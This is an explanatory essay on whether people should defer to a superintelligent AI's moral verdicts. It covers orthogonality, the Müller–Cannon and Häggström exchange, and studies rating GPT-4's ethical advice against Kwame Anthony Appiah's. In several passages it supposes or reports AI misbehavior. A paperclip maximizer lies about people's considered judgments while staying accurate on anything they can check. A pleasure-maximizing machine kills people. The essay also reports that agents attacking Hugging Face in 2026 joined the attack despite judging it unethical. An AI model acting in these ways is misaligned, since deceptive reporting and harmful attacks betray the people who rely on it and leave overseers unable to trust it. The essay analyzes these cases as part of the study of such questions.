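If moral truths exist, people could be as wrong about how much fish matter as they once were about the age of the Earth, and deferring to a better reasoner would make sense in principle. Never having felt pain may not stop a machine from judging how bad it is, since a doctor who has never had a kidney stone can learn from her patients that it is agony. A more serious difficulty is that no experiment shows how much a fish's pain matters.

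If morality depends on attitudes, a superintelligence could still show people that their attitudes conflict. Someone who thinks it is wrong to drown a kitten but fine to suffocate a fish may find that she can't defend the difference. But people's attitudes also differ from one another's. Suppose 60 percent of people would oppose fish farming after hearing every argument and 40 percent would accept it. The superintelligence could predict that split, but letting the majority decide is a further moral choice.

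If there are no moral facts, the machine's opinion about fish has no more authority than anyone else's, although its predictions would still be useful. Philosophers have not settled which view is right. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that those who hope to use AI to make people more moral assume that moral expertise is possible, an assumption that still needs to be examined in light of these disputes.

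### Asking what people would think after long reflection

Bostrom suggests a way to use a superintelligent AI without first settling what morality is. People who aren't sure how to value an outcome could ask the AI to estimate how they would value it if they were more intelligent, had better memories, and had thought about it carefully for a very long time. They could also ask the AI to work out what they meant by a badly worded request.

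Suppose a slave owner in 1800 had asked an AI about slavery. The AI might have predicted, without knowing any moral truths, that he would condemn slavery if he thought about it for long enough. But he might instead have used the time to invent better excuses. The right prediction depends on what counts as careful thought, and on how much he can change before he is no longer the same person.

Whether people should defer also depends on whose reflection the machine predicts. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, such as a patient refusing treatment, the ethicist rated how strongly each possible response involved four duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She then chose the response she thought was right, and the program looked for a rule that explained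 all her choices. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it predicted what one ethicist would say. A superintelligence could predict everyone's opinions, but somebody would still have to decide how to combine them.

Most importantly, the machine's goals must lead it to give an honest answer and act on it. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could predict people's considered judgments perfectly and then report whatever would get it more paperclips. People couldn't do a thousand years of thinking themselves to catch the lie, and a dishonest machine would be careful to be accurate about anything they could check. This is why Bostrom says that a superintelligence's original goals matter just as much even if people can leave decisions to it.

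### Two meanings of intelligence

According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine intelligent enough to understand ethics would not necessarily adopt good goals on its own. Bostrom, who named the thesis in 2012, treated intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". The thesis allows for exceptions, such as a goal of becoming less intelligent.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and doesn't show that a machine with bad goals is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that people switch between these two claims and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI. Even if an AI could have any goal, that doesn't tell us how many possible goals are bad, and AI companies don't choose goals at random.

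The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different objection. They summarize the usual argument for extinction risk like this:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. An AI of any intelligence can have any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but think the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" changes meaning between the two. In the first premise it means *general intelligence*, the whole range of human mental abilities at a higher level, while in the second it means *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

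They then try using "intelligence" in one sense throughout the argument. If it means general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, and a machine with general intelligence should be able to do this too. For example, someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life.

Müller and Cannon question whether a machine with only instrumental intelligence could be dangerous. An ordinary Go program is harmless because it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realize that it can't win if somebody switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a machine that can think of all this would never think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to them to assume that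 its thinking would stop just short of ethics.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the Go machine could think about ethics as well as anyone but wouldn't reach the conclusions that Müller and Cannon expect. He points out that intelligence also involves rejecting false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", then it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins. If "better" means "causing less suffering", the machine can agree that keeping the promise is better and still not care.

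The machine could also reflect on its goals, but it would judge any new goal by its current one, so it would nearly always refuse to change, like Gandhi with the pill. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip maximizer adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and offers to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximizer rewrites its goal because this leads to more paperclips.

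Häggström admits that his reply would fail if three disputed claims were all true:

- *Moral realism*: there is an objectively true morality.
- *Moral cognitivism*, in his sense: any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is.
- *Moral internalism*: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows it will act on it.

He is skeptical that all three claims are true but doesn't rule it out. If each claim independently has a 50 percent chance of being true, there is a 12.5 percent chance that all three are. If superintelligence would otherwise have a 20 percent chance of causing extinction, and the true morality requires sparing people, the risk falls only to 17.5 percent.

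An AI that acted on the true morality might not spare people. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers the possibility that it is right to create as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on this would rearrange all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion galaxies are used to create pleasure. If this compromise is wrong because it gives up the pleasure the Milky Way could have produced, a machine that was right about ethics could kill people, and few of them would want to defer to it.

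Häggström seems to be right on the main point. General intelligence includes the ability to understand ethics, but understanding a moral reason is different from being motivated by it. A good con artist, for example, understands trust very well. Some evidence of this in AI came in 2026, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face often recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and joined it anyway.

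Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply and answer that someone would have to show that a superintelligence could have moral insight without moral motivation. That is a fair demand, but anyone who expects the machine to behave well also has to show that moral insight would lead to moral motivation.

Their point about fixed goals is stronger. Häggström assumes that the machine has one final goal and judges everything by it, and he concedes that this makes part of his reply circular. A language model trained on human writing may have no such goal, and may reconsider its goals as people do, which could make it better or worse. So intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but how likely bad ones are depends on how people build the machine.

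In *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2015) doubts that getting a machine to behave ethically is especially difficult. Language models partly support his view, since they give sensible moral advice although nobody wrote them a complete definition of ethics. But giving good advice is easier than following it, as the attack on Hugging Face illustrates.

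### Accepting a verdict without understanding it

Even if a superintelligence has good goals and usually gives the right answer, people might have a reason not to simply accept its moral verdicts. If a mushroom expert says a mushroom is poisonous, nobody thinks less of a person who just believes her. But suppose a man asks an AI whether to move his mother into a nursing home, the AI says no, and he obeys. When his sister asks why, he can only answer that the AI said so. Something seems wrong with this, even if the AI was right.

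The philosopher Sarah McGrath asks why, if there are moral facts, people shouldn't get them from experts, as they get facts about mushrooms. Alison Hills, another philosopher, answers that people should aim for both true moral beliefs and moral understanding, which requires grasping why something is right.

The man with the AI's verdict lacks this understanding, so if his mother's health gets worse, he won't know whether the verdict still holds. He may do what is best for her, but out of obedience rather than because he sees why it is best. He also can't justify the decision to his mother, who has more right to an explanation than anyone.

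Deferring can still be better than working out the answer oneself. A father who knows he has always favored his younger son has good reason to ask someone else how to divide the inheritance. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may not have time to understand the hospital's guidelines before she follows them. In such cases, a lack of understanding is a smaller fault than unfairness or delay.

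A superintelligence could often explain its reasons, and someone who understood them would no longer need to defer. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes scholars who want AI advisers to work this way, questioning people's assumptions and helping them reflect rather than giving verdicts.

Some of the AI's explanations might be too complicated for any human to follow, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis still was in late 2026. Computers could check that proof because mathematicians agree on the rules of logic. People don't agree on the axioms of ethics, so no program can check a moral argument in the same way.

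The person who acts on the advice is still responsible for the result, because they heard the advice and chose to follow it. In the responsibility gap, by contrast, nobody could have predicted what the machine would do. A minister who closes a hospital because an AI recommended it owes the voters a reason, and they can't examine the claim that "the AI is wiser than us". Müller cites the politician Henry Kissinger, who saw a fundamental problem for democracy in relying on a supposedly superior system that can't explain its decisions.

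People don't seem eager to defer blindly to AI yet. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths are better. But people may not notice how much advice influences them, and they might be less careful with an adviser that had seemed right for 20 years.

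### How people rate AI's moral advice

Several studies have compared AI's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column. The best known is a 2025 study by Danica Dillion of the University of North Carolina and three colleagues. Scientific American reports that 900 people recruited online rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the advice covered 50 dilemmas, and the ratings differed significantly on every quality except nuance. In another part of the study, people slightly preferred the model's moral explanations to those of ordinary people.

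Most people are not experts in ethics, so they might miss subtle mistakes. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) therefore included 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi among the 187 participants in a pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They used 20 of Appiah's columns and an older model, GPT-4, and gave it one of his replies so that it would imitate his style. All the columns appeared after the model's release, so it couldn't have learned Appiah's answers in training.

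When participants rated single pieces of advice without knowing the source, GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah on a seven-point scale, a tiny difference (a standardized effect, or Cohen's *d*, of 0.08) that could easily be due to chance. When they saw both answers and had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's 57 percent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 percent of the time, but only 11 took part in this comparison, too few to show a real preference.

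The main experiment had 642 participants, none of them selected for expertise, and tested whether knowing the source mattered.

| What participants saw | Number of participants | How often they preferred AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 219 | 27.4 percent |
| The dilemma and both answers, with their sources | 211 | 46.8 percent |
| The dilemma and both answers, without their sources | 212 | 53.7 percent |

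The rise from 27.4 to 46.8 percent suggests that people trust AI more after reading its advice, though Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise could come from a difference in the questions. The first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which answer was more useful. Comparing the last two groups is more reliable, because they read the same answers and got the same question. Telling people which answer came from AI made them about seven percentage points less likely to choose it. People who saw the sources also rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points higher than the AI's (*d* = 0.18).

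In four of the 20 dilemmas, including one about moving other people's unattended things on a beach, reading the advice made people less likely to prefer AI. Appiah had said clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

### Why high ratings don't show moral accuracy

All these studies measure *perceived* expertise, which can come from good writing. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults who didn't know the sources rated GPT-4's moral judgments above those of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to the model's style. Meincke and colleagues reduced the problem by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah, but they acknowledge they couldn't separate the quality of the advice from the quality of the writing. In the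 persuasion experiments, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, so a confident and fluent adviser could also win people over with bad moral arguments.

Even raters who ignored style would judge the advice by their own moral beliefs. In the same study, slave owners in 1800 would probably have given low ratings to an adviser who told them to free their slaves. Those ratings would have accurately measured their opinions but would have been a terrible guide to what they should do.

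Tests that compare a model's answers with people's have the same problem. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that existing tests mostly check whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen cases. Suppose 100 moral questions have correct answers, and the human answers used for marking are right on 80 of them. A model that copies the human answers scores 100 percent, while a superintelligence that gets every question right scores 80 percent, because it loses marks on the 20 questions where people could have learned from it.

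A model's moral advice can also change without anyone discovering anything about morality. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, so someone who deferred to it on them might have changed her mind because of a software update. The paper suggests several possible causes, including that calculating total benefits is easier to program than respecting rights, and that developers bring in their own ethical views. The model may also pick up its users' opinions and reinforce them by repeating them as advice.

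Researchers can find some moral mistakes without knowing the right answers. If a model's answers allow Anna to break a promise but not Maria, and the cases differ only in the names, at least one answer is wrong. Researchers can also check the factual claims behind an answer, such as whether fish feel pain. These tests would rule out some poor moral advisers, but a model that passed them could still be consistently wrong, so people would have to examine its reasons for themselves.
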